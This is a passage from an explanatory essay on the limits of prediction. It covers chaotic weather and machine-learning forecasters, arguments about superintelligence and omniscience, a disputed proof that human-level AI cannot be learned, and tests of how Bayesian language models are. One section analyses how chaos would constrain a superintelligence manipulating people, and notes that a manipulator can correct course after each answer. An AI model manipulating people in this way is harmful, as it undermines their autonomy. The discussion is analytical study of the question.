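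Researchers also disagree about how much the smallest scales matter in practice. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, scientists widely accept Lorenz's theory but have doubts about the model behind it, which used equations for two-dimensional flow. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that errors in the large-scale pattern may often set the limit on local forecasts. If they are right, better measurements of large weather systems could still improve forecasts a good deal, even if nobody measures the eddies.

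### About a day per decade

Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet estimated in 2015 that forecasts had been gaining about one day of useful range per decade, so a six-day forecast was about as good as a five-day forecast ten years earlier. If errors double every 1.5 days, gaining one day requires reducing the starting errors by about 37%, or an equivalent improvement in the model.

It is hard to say how much of this came from computing, from observations and from methods, because they depend on one another. Finer grids need faster computers. Forecasting centres need good methods and a lot of computing to combine huge numbers of satellite readings into one consistent picture of the atmosphere, a process called data assimilation.

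In the early 1980s, forecasts were much worse for the southern hemisphere than for the northern, although the same models and computers produced both. The south is mostly ocean and had few weather stations or balloons. By the early 2000s, satellites had nearly closed the gap, with the help of better assimilation, the process of combining observations with a model's forecast. By this rough comparison, observations made a large difference, but only once forecasters had learned to use them.

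Forecasters have also become better at measuring their own uncertainty. A weather centre typically runs about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. If 40 of them produce heavy rain, the chance of heavy rain is about 80%. Palmer describes how relief agencies now send food and medicine before a disaster when the forecast probability passes a threshold they set in advance. The agencies benefit from the forecast even though it may turn out wrong.

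### Learning the weather from its history

A machine-learning model learns from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, instead of solving the equations of physics. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, takes two snapshots of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the next one, six hours later. It then uses that prediction as input for the next step, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

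*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which models of this kind beat leading physical models at forecasts up to ten days ahead. Once trained, they can run 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast. Forecasting centres have begun to use them in daily work, and *AICON* (2026) describes one such global model.

This success surprised many experts. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an old estimate that forecasting from past data would need about 10^30 years of records. Current models learn from about 40 years. The estimate assumed a forecaster who searches the records for a day much like today, and the atmosphere can vary in so many ways that a close match almost never occurs. A neural network instead learns a general rule for how the weather changes, and can apply what it learned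 from a storm in one region to a similar storm elsewhere. The estimate shows how badly one method would work, but people had taken it as a reason to doubt learning from data in general.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the data's coarseness also helps. They tested this on a small artificial system with 8 slow variables, which stand for large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones, which stand for small disturbances. A network given only the slow variables, at long intervals, predicted them about seven times as accurately as one given all the variables at short intervals. The first network learned the average effect of the fast variables and avoided their rapidly growing errors.

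Pangu-Weather, a model from Huawei, showed a similar pattern. Forecasts from the version that steps forward 24 hours at a time stayed useful for 9.3 days, while those from the one-hour version stayed useful for only 2 days. This comparison is harder to interpret, because the one-hour version has to run 24 times to cover a day, which gives its own errors more chances to build up.

Machine-learning forecasts still depend heavily on physical models. The training data usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that uses a physical model to fill the gaps between observations. Palmer points out that machine-learning models also start their forecasts from states that a physical model helped to produce. The small amount of computation needed to run a forecast doesn't include the computation used to prepare the training data and starting states.

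Machine-learning models also perform poorly on extremes unlike any in their training data, as Hassanzadeh and colleagues note. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine models for a simulated year and found that some became numerically unstable, drifted away from realistic weather or stopped reproducing the seasons. Chen and colleagues examined a forecast from June 2021 by four models that produce many possible outcomes. The models did poorly at reproducing the fast early growth of very small errors, so a researcher who used them to measure the limits of prediction could overestimate how predictable the weather is.

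Beyond two weeks, a forecaster can still predict slow changes, such as those driven by ocean temperatures. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, trained a model to predict only the slowly varying parts of the weather. It was about as skilful as the leading physical forecast, from the European weather centre ECMWF, and better on several measures five to six weeks ahead. With this kind of forecast, a forecaster might be able to say that a month will probably be wetter than usual, but not which days will be wet.

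### Thirty days, with the future already known

Vonich and Hakim seemed to break the two-week limit. They started GraphCast from the recorded state of the atmosphere at 732 times in 2020, two for each day, and compared each forecast with what had happened. For each starting time, they calculated how to change the starting state to reduce the error, made a small change and ran the forecast again, repeating the process many times.

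Adjusting the starting states reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In a smaller set of 61 cases with longer adjustment periods, forecasts stayed useful for about 27.5 days by a common standard and kept some detectable skill until day 33. The adjustments were no larger than the usual uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere. On average, they strengthened the air circulation in the tropics, which other evidence suggests ERA5 underestimates.

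Nobody could have issued these forecasts in advance, because the method needs to know the weather it is supposed to predict. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this, and they have no way to find the right starting state in real time. The long forecasts also needed extremely fine adjustments to the starting state. When Vonich and Hakim used numbers with about seven digits, the loss of precision made it hardly worthwhile to fit the starting state to more than 14 days of weather, so they used about sixteen digits for 32 days. By comparison, a thermometer that reads to a tenth of a degree gives three or four digits.

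They argued that the result still shows that the atmosphere is predictable for longer than scientists had believed, since a starting state exists from which the forecast stays accurate. But the adjustments may have made up for flaws in GraphCast as well as errors in the recorded weather. When they gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%, on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day.

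Vonich and Hakim (2026) then tested this possibility directly in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. They adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each stretch of weather and kept the starting state unchanged.

| What they adjusted | Reduction in GraphCast's error over ten days |
|---|---|
| Starting state only | 79% |
| Model only | 76% |
| Both | 80% |
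| Model, with a separate adjustment for each day | 87% |

Changing the model worked nearly as well as changing the starting state, so a large improvement does not show which of them was wrong. In a further test, a change to the starting state was accepted only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. Under this rule, the new starting states alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31% instead of 79%, while Pangu-Weather's improvement rose from 14% to 21%. Some of the changes therefore seem to correct real errors in the starting state.

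Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain how to interpret their 30-day result, because they can't separate real correction from fitting to a known answer. The result gives some reason to doubt that two weeks is a hard limit for large weather patterns, but it doesn't show that anyone could forecast a month ahead. Even if a suitable starting state exists, a forecaster has to pick it out from all the others that fit today's measurements.

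### Which systems no intelligence could predict

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses chaos to argue that intelligence has ceilings. Heninger and Johnson are researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Their target is an idea that Pierre-Simon Laplace described in 1814, of a mind that knows every force and the position of every particle and can therefore calculate the whole future. They consider a superintelligence with as much thinking power, memory and computing as the laws of physics allow, so any ceiling on it also applies to weaker systems.

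They argue that predicting a chaotic system far ahead requires perfect knowledge of its starting state, which no one can have. Instruments have limited precision, calculations involve rounding, and outside influences disturb the system. An intelligent agent could reduce some of these errors, but it could not remove the uncertainty that quantum mechanics imposes on the positions and speeds of atoms. Chaos can amplify that uncertainty until it affects things people can see.

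By a crude estimate, an error the size of an atom (about 10^-10 metres) that doubled every 1.5 days would take 53 doublings, or about 80 days, to grow to the size of a large storm (about 10^6 metres). It would take less time if small errors grow faster, as Lorenz argued.

Heninger and Johnson accept that a lot remains predictable. No one can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but it's safe to predict that July will be warmer than January. A superintelligence might also find patterns that people have missed in chaotic systems. But some systems can settle into any of several kinds of behaviour, or change their typical behaviour in unpredictable ways, and then even the averages can be impossible to forecast.

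They put the limit for weather at about ten days, after which they say a simulation does worse than a guess based on the local climate. That is reasonable for a single detailed forecast, but too pessimistic for averages over many forecasts, which Vonich and Hakim say keep some skill for up to about 23 days.

Their more important example is the human brain. They report that individual neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, though the same neurons can also behave regularly. If chaos makes some human behaviour unpredictable, they argue, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people precisely over a long period. An accurate simulation of a whole brain might also be much harder to build, or even impossible on an ordinary computer.

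The argument is much weaker for brains than for weather. Heninger and Johnson say it is an open question whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic. Chaos in the parts does not always make the whole unpredictable. The air molecules in a tyre move chaotically, yet a mechanic can predict the pressure. A shop can expect a half-price sale to bring in customers without knowing what any neuron will do. Some of people's choices may be unpredictable and others very predictable, and a manipulator could concentrate on the predictable ones.

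### Control without long forecasts

One reply, attributed to John von Neumann, is that scientists will predict stable processes and control unstable ones. Someone balancing a broom on an open hand can't predict which way it will lean a minute from now, but they can keep it upright by watching it and moving their hand whenever it starts to tip. They only have to predict the next fraction of a second, because each correction removes the error before it grows large.

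This also works for chaotic systems. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how small, well-timed nudges can keep a chaotic system close to a regular cycle that it would otherwise soon leave. Small nudges are enough because chaotic systems are sensitive to small changes, which is also why long forecasts of them fail.

The controller has to observe the system often and push it in the right direction before the error gets too big. Engineers can do this with a laser or an electronic circuit, but nobody has enough sensors or suitable ways of pushing the air to steer the world's weather. A disturbance as small as a butterfly's flight might change where a storm forms weeks later, but no one could choose a disturbance that would send the storm out to sea.

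An agent can often protect its plans from an unpredictable system instead of controlling it. A farmer with a greenhouse needs a less accurate forecast than one with an open field. Similarly, a manipulator doesn't need to predict a conversation a month ahead, because it can adjust what it says after each answer. Heninger and Johnson's point about long-term manipulation therefore applies mainly to plans that can't be corrected. An AI that lost contact with its target, or had only one chance to act, would depend much more on prediction.

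### How far people are from the ceiling

Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that prediction has real limits, but says this does not mean that people are close to them. He was responding partly to Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher who argued that uncertainty about the future limits how intelligent anything can usefully be.

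Sotala's main evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest in which volunteers answered questions such as whether Greece would leave the European Union by a certain date. The contest used Brier scores, which measure the gap between a forecast and the result. On the contest's scale, a perfect forecast scores 0 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.5. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.08 if it happens and 1.28 if it doesn't. After the first year, the best forecasters averaged 0.25 and the others 0.37. The best forecasters also predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away.

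Most of these top forecasters had no special knowledge of the subjects. They broke each question into parts, looked for different ways the event could happen and revised their estimates often. Sotala suggests that an AI could follow many such lines of research at once and combine more causes in one model. He cites research which found that people can usually handle only about three causes when they imagine how a situation will develop.

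The contest shows that ordinary forecasters had considerable room to improve, but not how much room the best ones had left, since nobody knows the lowest score the available evidence allowed. Sotala also cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who think long-term political forecasting is nearly impossible. They ask how the 20th century would have gone if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and whether anyone could have known.

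In some fields, better methods and instruments have extended the practical limit of prediction. Sotala points out that weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork before modern meteorology. But a superintelligence that took over today's weather forecasting would probably extend detailed forecasts by only a few days unless it also improved the measurements. In politics or business, where forecasters use much less of the available information, it might improve forecasts more.

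Even an event that no one predicted can have predictable consequences. Sotala quotes Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, who doubt that their best forecasters could have foreseen the attacks of 11 September 2001. But they think that, after the attacks, those forecasters could have estimated how likely the United States was to threaten the Taliban with military action and how likely the Taliban were to hand over Osama bin Laden.

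## A claimed proof that human-level AI cannot be learned

In medical diagnosis, researchers had a model but found it hard to draw conclusions from it. Learning a model can also be hard. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that no practical method can learn from examples to behave even slightly like a human being. If they are right, nobody will build a human-level system by machine learning in the foreseeable future, let alone a superintelligence. Michael Guerzhoy, who works on machine learning at the University of Toronto, replied that their result is true but concerns a different problem.

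### Dr Ingenia's task

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect examples of human behaviour free of errors and bias, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that thinking is a form of computation, so at least one program that behaves like a person must exist.

Each example is a pair (s, b), where s is a situation and b is what someone did in it. Both are strings of binary digits, and s has n digits. The pairs come from a distribution D, which determines how often each one turns up. The problem, called AI-by-Learning, is to take a size limit K and a supply of examples from D, and find a program A of at most K bits that satisfies

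Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that a person might show in situation s. The fraction |B_s| / |B| is therefore the probability that a behaviour chosen at random is one a person might show, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program's score must exceed this. Dr Ingenia's method can fail most of the time, as long as it finds such a program with probability at least δ(n).

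Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be small, provided they shrink no faster than one over some polynomial, such as 1/n^2. Suppose both equal 1/n^2, situations are 100 digits long, and two of eight possible behaviours are human-like in each situation. Random choice scores 25%, so the program needs to score only 25.01%, and the method has to produce such a program only once in 10,000 attempts.

The method also has to be tractable, which rules out memorizing the right behaviour for each of the 2^100 situations.

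### A puzzle about strings

The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n binary digits and y is a single digit, and guarantees that one of these statements is true:

- Some fast program M of at most k bits always predicts y from x, so Pr[M(x) = y] = 1.
- No program of at most k bits does noticeably better than a coin toss, so Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)) for every such program, where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

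The problem is to decide which statement is true. With n = 100 and c = 0.1, the margin in the second statement is about 10^-19, so the two cases differ almost as much as they could. But the only obvious way to tell them apart is to search for the program among about 2^k candidates. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that the problem is intractable under standard assumptions.

Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would solve this puzzle too:

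1. Take any instance of the puzzle. Treat each string x as a situation and each digit y as the human behaviour, and set K equal to k.
2. Run the learning method on these pairs to get a program A.
3. Test A on fresh pairs and count its correct answers.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
5. If that program clearly beats 50%, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

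If a perfect program exists, the method should sometimes find one that beats chance. With a success rate of one in 10,000, it would almost certainly find one within 50,000 runs, and a few billion fresh pairs per run would be enough to distinguish a score of 50.01% from luck. These numbers are large but grow only polynomially. If no perfect program exists, no program the method could return will noticeably beat chance, because all of them have at most k bits. The procedure would therefore solve an intractable problem quickly, so no fast method for AI-by-Learning can exist.

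Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem. They infer that the real task is at least as hard, because real engineers have worse data than Dr Ingenia. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human only until someone tests it rigorously. They also argue that learning separate abilities and combining them would not help, because anyone who could do that quickly could also build the whole system quickly.

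### The step where D changes meaning

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) tests the proof on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Replacing "situation" with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "label" leaves the mathematics unchanged. The proof would then show that no practical method can learn to label these photographs, but a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. Guerzhoy also gives a much easier task, deciding whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A program can do this by averaging the pixels, but the same reasoning would also imply that the task is impossible to learn.

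The error is in the first step of the reduction, which replaces human behaviour with the puzzle's pairs but keeps the symbol D.

| Stage of the argument | What D contains | What the method has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Dr Ingenia's task | Situations and what people do in them | Human behaviour |
| The formal problem | Any pairs that a fast program could generate | Whatever rule produced them |
| The reduction | Strings and digits from an arbitrary puzzle | The puzzle's hidden rule, if it has one |

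A method that works on human behaviour might fail completely on the puzzle, which van Rooij and colleagues say has no special connection to human cognition. Steps 2 to 5 would then not show whether a perfect program exists. The reduction works only if the method succeeds on every distribution that a fast program could generate. Guerzhoy points out that the proof in their appendix assumes this, since it requires a method that learns "regardless of the distribution".

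If D means human behaviour, nobody has shown that the problem is hard. If D can be any such distribution, the theorem holds, but it concerns learning arbitrary functions from examples, which theorists have considered intractable since the 1980s. It would be a similar mistake to call a particular logic puzzle hard because logic puzzles in general are NP-hard, since a computer can solve the puzzle quickly if each condition involves at most two variables.

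This also undermines the claim that the real task is at least as hard as Dr Ingenia's. Clean data make her task easier, but having to succeed on every distribution may make it much harder.

The theorem also doesn't show that existing systems fall short of its low standard. In the example with eight behaviours, a program that acted like a person in 1% of situations and chose at random in the rest would score 25.75%, above the required 25.01%. A system can be highly accurate and still be wrong in exponentially many situations, as Van Rooij and colleagues say AI systems will be. A program that erred in one situation in a million would be wrong in about 10^24 of the 2^100 situations.

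The limit on program length matters even for arbitrary functions, because Hirahara's result concerns methods that must return a program not much longer than the shortest one that works. An engineer with spare memory would accept a longer program, and the usual evidence that finding one is also hard comes from cryptography. Hirahara and Nanashima, in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica*, describe basing the hardness of learning on NP-hardness as a key challenge that has lasted for decades.

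### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy thinks that someone could try to prove that machines cannot learn human-level behaviour, but would face three barriers. He does not claim to have shown that machines can learn it.

One difficulty is defining human-like behaviour precisely enough for a mathematical proof. Van Rooij and colleagues restrict D to distributions that a fast program could generate, which fits their assumption that thinking is computation. But this excludes very little, because a fast program could also generate illegal chess moves and gibberish, whereas human chess moves follow the rules and human sentences mostly follow a grammar. A proof could avoid needing an exact definition by showing that human behaviour is almost arbitrary in some relevant sense, but nobody has shown that.

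Another approach is to look for a hard problem inside human behaviour. People can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, including ones that scramble a message so thoroughly that no known method can learn the rule from inputs and outputs alone. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and would write down intermediate steps. The rule might be easy to learn if the data included those steps, while leaving them out might make the problem impossible but uninteresting, as when someone encrypts messages with a secret one-time pad.

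People may also use only algorithms close to known ones. If the training data include a published description or a program for each, the learner doesn't have to rediscover them. Guerzhoy acknowledges that nobody has written a program that generates human behaviour in general, or shown that anyone could. To get around this barrier, a proof would have to identify a part of human behaviour that is both impossible to learn and worth learning.

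### Why no learner suits every problem

The remaining barrier is inductive bias. Suppose a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of the eight strings of three binary digits. There are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. After a learner has seen the labels of seven strings, two rules still fit, and they disagree about the eighth. Averaged over all 256 rules, every learner therefore gets the last label right half the time. This is a small case of the No Free Lunch theorems, which show that no learner is better than another on average across all possible functions.

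A learner in this example is limited by lack of information, whereas one in Perfect-vs-Chance is limited by lack of computing power, because an ideal Bayesian agent could try every program of up to k bits. In both cases, a learner does better by favouring certain rules if those rules are common in the problems it meets.

The networks that first did well on ImageNet were convolutional networks, which are biased towards rules that treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in a picture. They slide small filters across the image, which works because an edge or an eye looks much the same in one corner as in another. A filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels of a black-and-white image has nine adjustable numbers, whereas connecting every pixel of a 256 × 256 image to every point in a layer of the same size would require about 4.3 billion.

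A problem that is practically impossible for one kind of learner can be easy for another. Suppose someone secretly chooses some positions in a 100-digit string of 0s and 1s, and labels each string 1 if an odd number of those positions contain a 1, and 0 otherwise. If the secret positions in a four-digit string were the first and third, 1010 would be labeled 0 and 1000 would be labeled 1. An online post, *the subset parity learning problem*, presents this kind of task as a guessing game in which the learner has practically no chance of reaching 51% accuracy. The result applies to learners that use only averages over many examples, which is roughly how neural networks train. A guess with one wrong position does no better than a coin toss, so such a learner can't tell when it is close. But a learner that treats each example as an equation can usually find the secret positions from about 110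 examples, using little more than school algebra.

A sound version of the Ingenia Theorem is therefore that no fast method can learn every rule that a fast program can follow, if the usual assumptions are true. A real learner succeeds when the world's structure suits its inductive bias. In another paper, Hirahara and Nanashima describe, without any unproved assumption, which sequences a fast method can learn to predict. They link predictability to compression, in which a program encodes each new symbol using what it has learned from the earlier ones. Ordinary compression software can shrink English text to less than half its size, so human writing is far from arbitrary, but this doesn't show how much of human thought a machine could learn from that writing.

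### The 2026 restatement

Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. The same year, van Rooij and Guest, two of the original researchers, restated their position in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, writing that the Sun will die before anyone creates human-level AI by machine learning. They cite the theorem as an established result and do not discuss Guerzhoy's objection in the main text.

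The published article softens one claim from a draft, changing "cannot possibly" to "cannot realistically" and denying only that AI systems can approximate human cognition reliably across all domains. The new wording puts more weight on the generality of human thought. But people can't learn arbitrary functions from examples either, so that generality doesn't show that human behaviour is close to an arbitrary distribution. Hardly anyone could work out the secret positions in the 100-digit strings from labelled examples alone.

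In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) also argues from evolution that if producing creatures with human-level language were intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. His conclusion seems too strong, for the same reason as the theorem he criticizes. Evolution had to succeed only once, on one planet, and a single success does not provide a fast method for every NP problem. Evolution also did not learn by copying examples of human behaviour. It does show that physical processes can produce human intelligence, but not that engineers can do it in a reasonable time.

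Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that anyone who calls it inevitable must first prove that a fast method exists. That standard is reasonable for a claim of inevitability, but someone who only thinks human-level AI is likely can rely on evidence, as people do with most forecasts about technology.

Some of van Rooij and Guest's other arguments do not depend on the theorem. In a news item from Radboud University, where van Rooij works, Guest points out that people made tables to predict the tides long before they understood what caused them. Similarly, a system that predicts what people will do may not explain how they think. This is a good warning for psychologists, but predictions can be useful without an explanation, as a tide table is to a ship's captain.

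The theorem also measures success by how closely a program matches human behaviour rather than by how well it performs a task. AlphaZero would probably have lost marks for some of its best chess moves if it had been scored on how closely it matched human players.

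## Language models compared with the Bayesian ideal

A language model learns from examples, as Dr Ingenia's method had to, but its examples are real texts and its task is to predict the next word. Although nobody programs Bayes' rule into it, training pushes its predictions towards those an ideal Bayesian agent would make from the same text. Researchers have begun to measure how close it gets and how much computation each improvement requires.

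### How predicting words leads towards Bayes' rule

Suppose a network trains on the garage's records of 220 cars with dim headlights. The next words are "flat battery" in 180 records and "other fault" in 40. Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty of −log2(q) per record, where q is the probability it gave to the words that came next. If it always gives "flat battery" a probability of 50%, the average penalty is 1 bit. If it gives 99%, the average is 1.22 bits, because the penalty for each of the 40 exceptions is so large. The lowest average, 0.68 bits, comes at 82%, which is the answer the mechanic got from Bayes' rule.

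*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) gives the general result for training texts that each depend on something hidden, such as which fault a car has. The predictor with the lowest possible average penalty combines the predictions for every possible hidden fact, weighting each by its posterior probability given the text so far. The result assumes unlimited training data and a network flexible enough to represent this predictor. The prior comes from the training texts, so a network trained on records full of mistakes will learn to predict the mistakes.

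Quickscore had to start its calculation again for each patient, whereas a trained network reuses what it learned. Researchers call this amortized inference, because the computation done in training is spread over later uses. Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind described in 2022, has 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and writing an answer takes about two. Training Chinchilla therefore took as much computation as writing about 4 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. But if theorists are right about NP-hard problems, the fixed amount of work a network does for each token won't be enough for the hardest diagnostic cases.

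### Predictions that drift

Nobody knows the correct posterior for ordinary text, so Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether models' predictions have the martingale property, as Bayesian predictions should. This means that an agent's current estimate equals the average of its possible next estimates, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. If the agent expected its estimate to rise, it should have raised it already. Suppose a coin lands heads 30 times in 50 tosses, and a Bayesian agent started with no idea of the coin's bias. The agent gives the next toss a 59.6% chance of heads. Its estimate for the following toss rises to 60.4% if that toss is heads and falls to 58.5% if it is tails, and the weighted average of the two is again 59.6%.

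Falck and colleagues gave language models a list of results, had them continue it by feeding each output back in, and checked whether their predictions drifted on average. After 50 coin tosses, most models stayed close to the Bayesian range for the next 25, although GPT-4 often did not. Over the next 100 tosses, more models drifted out of that range. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed a test with numbers drawn from a bell curve. Some models' uncertainty also shrank too slowly as they saw more data.

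Falck and colleagues concluded that language models do not learn from examples in a prompt in a Bayesian way. But the martingale property holds only for an agent that treats the order of the results as irrelevant, and a model trained on the internet might reasonably assign some probability to a long list of digits changing its pattern. Small errors also build up over a long list. A 1% chance of error at each step becomes a 63% chance of at least one error over 100 steps, which is why Falck and colleagues relied mainly on short continuations. The models they tested are also several generations old. Still, the drift would matter to a drug company that used such a model to fill in missing patients in a trial, because the result could depend on the order in which they were filled in.

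### Small networks with known answers

Agarwal and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing tasks with a known posterior. In one task, a secret code matches 20 symbols to 20 others. The network sees some pairs and predicts the next. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible codes, far too many to memorize. A network with 2.67 million parameters learned to rule out the symbols already used and treat the rest as equally likely. Its uncertainty differed from the correct amount by only 0.003 bits on average.

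In a harder task, a process moved at random between five hidden states and produced symbols that gave clues to its current state. After each symbol, the network had to update its estimate of the state and allow for the state having changed. The network's average error was 0.000075 bits on sequences of the length it had trained on, and 0.029 bits on sequences two and a half times as long.

These networks were transformers, the design behind most current language models. An older design, the LSTM, did about as well on the secret code but failed to track the hidden states, with an error of about 0.4 bits. A plain network with no mechanism for relating positions in a sequence failed on both tasks. All three designs trained on the same objective, so the differences came from their inductive biases.

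Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, found a task that larger transformers could not learn either. Sixteen symbols are arranged in a circle. A hidden rule either moves every symbol the same number of places or matches the symbols one-to-one arbitrarily, and both kinds of rule are equally likely. The first example is equally likely under both. If the second example shows the same shift as the first, it is 15 times as likely under a shift rule, because under an arbitrary rule the match could have been any of the 15 remaining symbols. A third example with the same shift multiplies the odds by 14, to 210 to 1, which makes the probability of a shift 99.5%.

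A small transformer learned to do this fairly well when the symbols were the numbers 0 to 15. The researchers then gave the symbols new random names in every sequence, with a key at the start that showed their order. An ideal Bayesian agent would do equally well with the key, but the transformer failed:

| Symbols | Parameters | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 2.8 million | 0.12 bits |
| Numbers | 152 million | 0.005 bits |
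| New names each time, with a key | 2.8 million | 1.28 bits |
| New names each time, with a key | 316 million | 1.17 bits |
| Random names that never change | 2.8 million | 0.009 bits |

Training a medium-sized network more than three times as long did not help either. A separate network learned to read the key perfectly, but a network that had to read the key and then shift a symbol was right only 18.6% of the time, against 6.25% for guessing. So transformers could learn each step but not how to combine them. Because the evidence was sufficient, this was a computational limit, and using 112 times as many parameters barely changed it. The researchers did not test whether writing out the intermediate steps would have helped.

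### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests full-sized language models as flight-booking assistants. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated customer, then is told which one the customer wanted. The customer's preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time are hidden, but only 624 sets of preferences are possible, so an ordinary program can apply Bayes' rule exactly.

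| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, no extra training | 37% | 37% |
| The same model, trained on customers' real choices | 50% | 61% |
| The same model, trained on the Bayesian program's guesses | 57% | 76% |

A random guess would be right 33% of the time. Gemma 2 did not improve over four more rounds, and asking models to reason step by step made no meaningful difference. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

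Training on the Bayesian program's guesses improved the model more than training on the correct answers, even though many of the guesses were wrong. With unlimited data, training on correct answers should also lead to the Bayesian prediction, by the argument about the garage records, but the models had only 6,240 practice conversations. The correct answer is the customer's real choice. That choice is noisy training data because it depends partly on preferences the conversation has not yet revealed, while the program's guess depends only on the evidence. The trained models also got better at recommending hotels and at recommending products in a web shop, where an exact Bayesian program would be hard to write.

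Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, compared the two trained Gemma models. The model trained to imitate the Bayesian program agreed with it 84% of the time, while the model trained on real choices agreed with it 69% of the time. The researchers could estimate which preferences each model attributed to the customer from the activity in its middle layers. When they replaced some of that activity with the pattern for a different preference, the first model's recommendation usually responded as the Bayesian program's would have, with a score of 77%. The second model scored 52%, close to chance.

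The researchers also put the first model's estimated beliefs into the exact formula for choosing a flight. Agreement with the Bayesian program rose only from 84% to 86%, so most of the remaining error came from the beliefs rather than from how the model used them. For the second model, agreement rose from 69% to 78%. These results concern one small task with a clear correct answer, and the people who trained the models already had a program that could solve it exactly.

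### How much computing halves the error

For ordinary text, researchers can still measure how the average penalty falls as networks grow. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to more than 400 DeepMind models:

average penalty = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The penalty uses natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits. This kind of formula is called a scaling law. For Chinchilla, it gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94.

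The 1.69 is the error that would remain for any network of this kind, however large it was and however much text it trained on, because writers can continue a sentence in many ways. An ideal Bayesian agent would face a similar informational limit. The other 0.25 is the reducible error. Halving the part that depends on network size takes 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, times as many parameters, and halving the part that depends on the amount of text takes about 12 times as much text. Computation grows with the product of the two, so halving the reducible error takes about 91 times as much computation. That would mean 540 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens. Halving it again would take another factor of 91, or about 8,300 times the original computation.

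These exponents are uncertain. When Besiroglu and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI refitted the formula in 2024, they found errors in the original estimates, and their figures imply a factor of about 49. With either set of estimates, the resources needed follow a power law, which is much slower than the exponential growth of exact inference but still steep. The formula also describes an average over all text. Dalal and colleagues' task with changing names shows that a particular skill may hardly improve with size. Other skills may improve a great deal while the average barely changes, because a few words in a long proof can decide whether it is correct.

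Better methods can replace some of that computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, better methods alone would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 91 in a little over four years. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips grows by roughly a third each year, so a 91-fold increase would take about 16 years. Companies have increased their computing power faster than this mainly by spending more.

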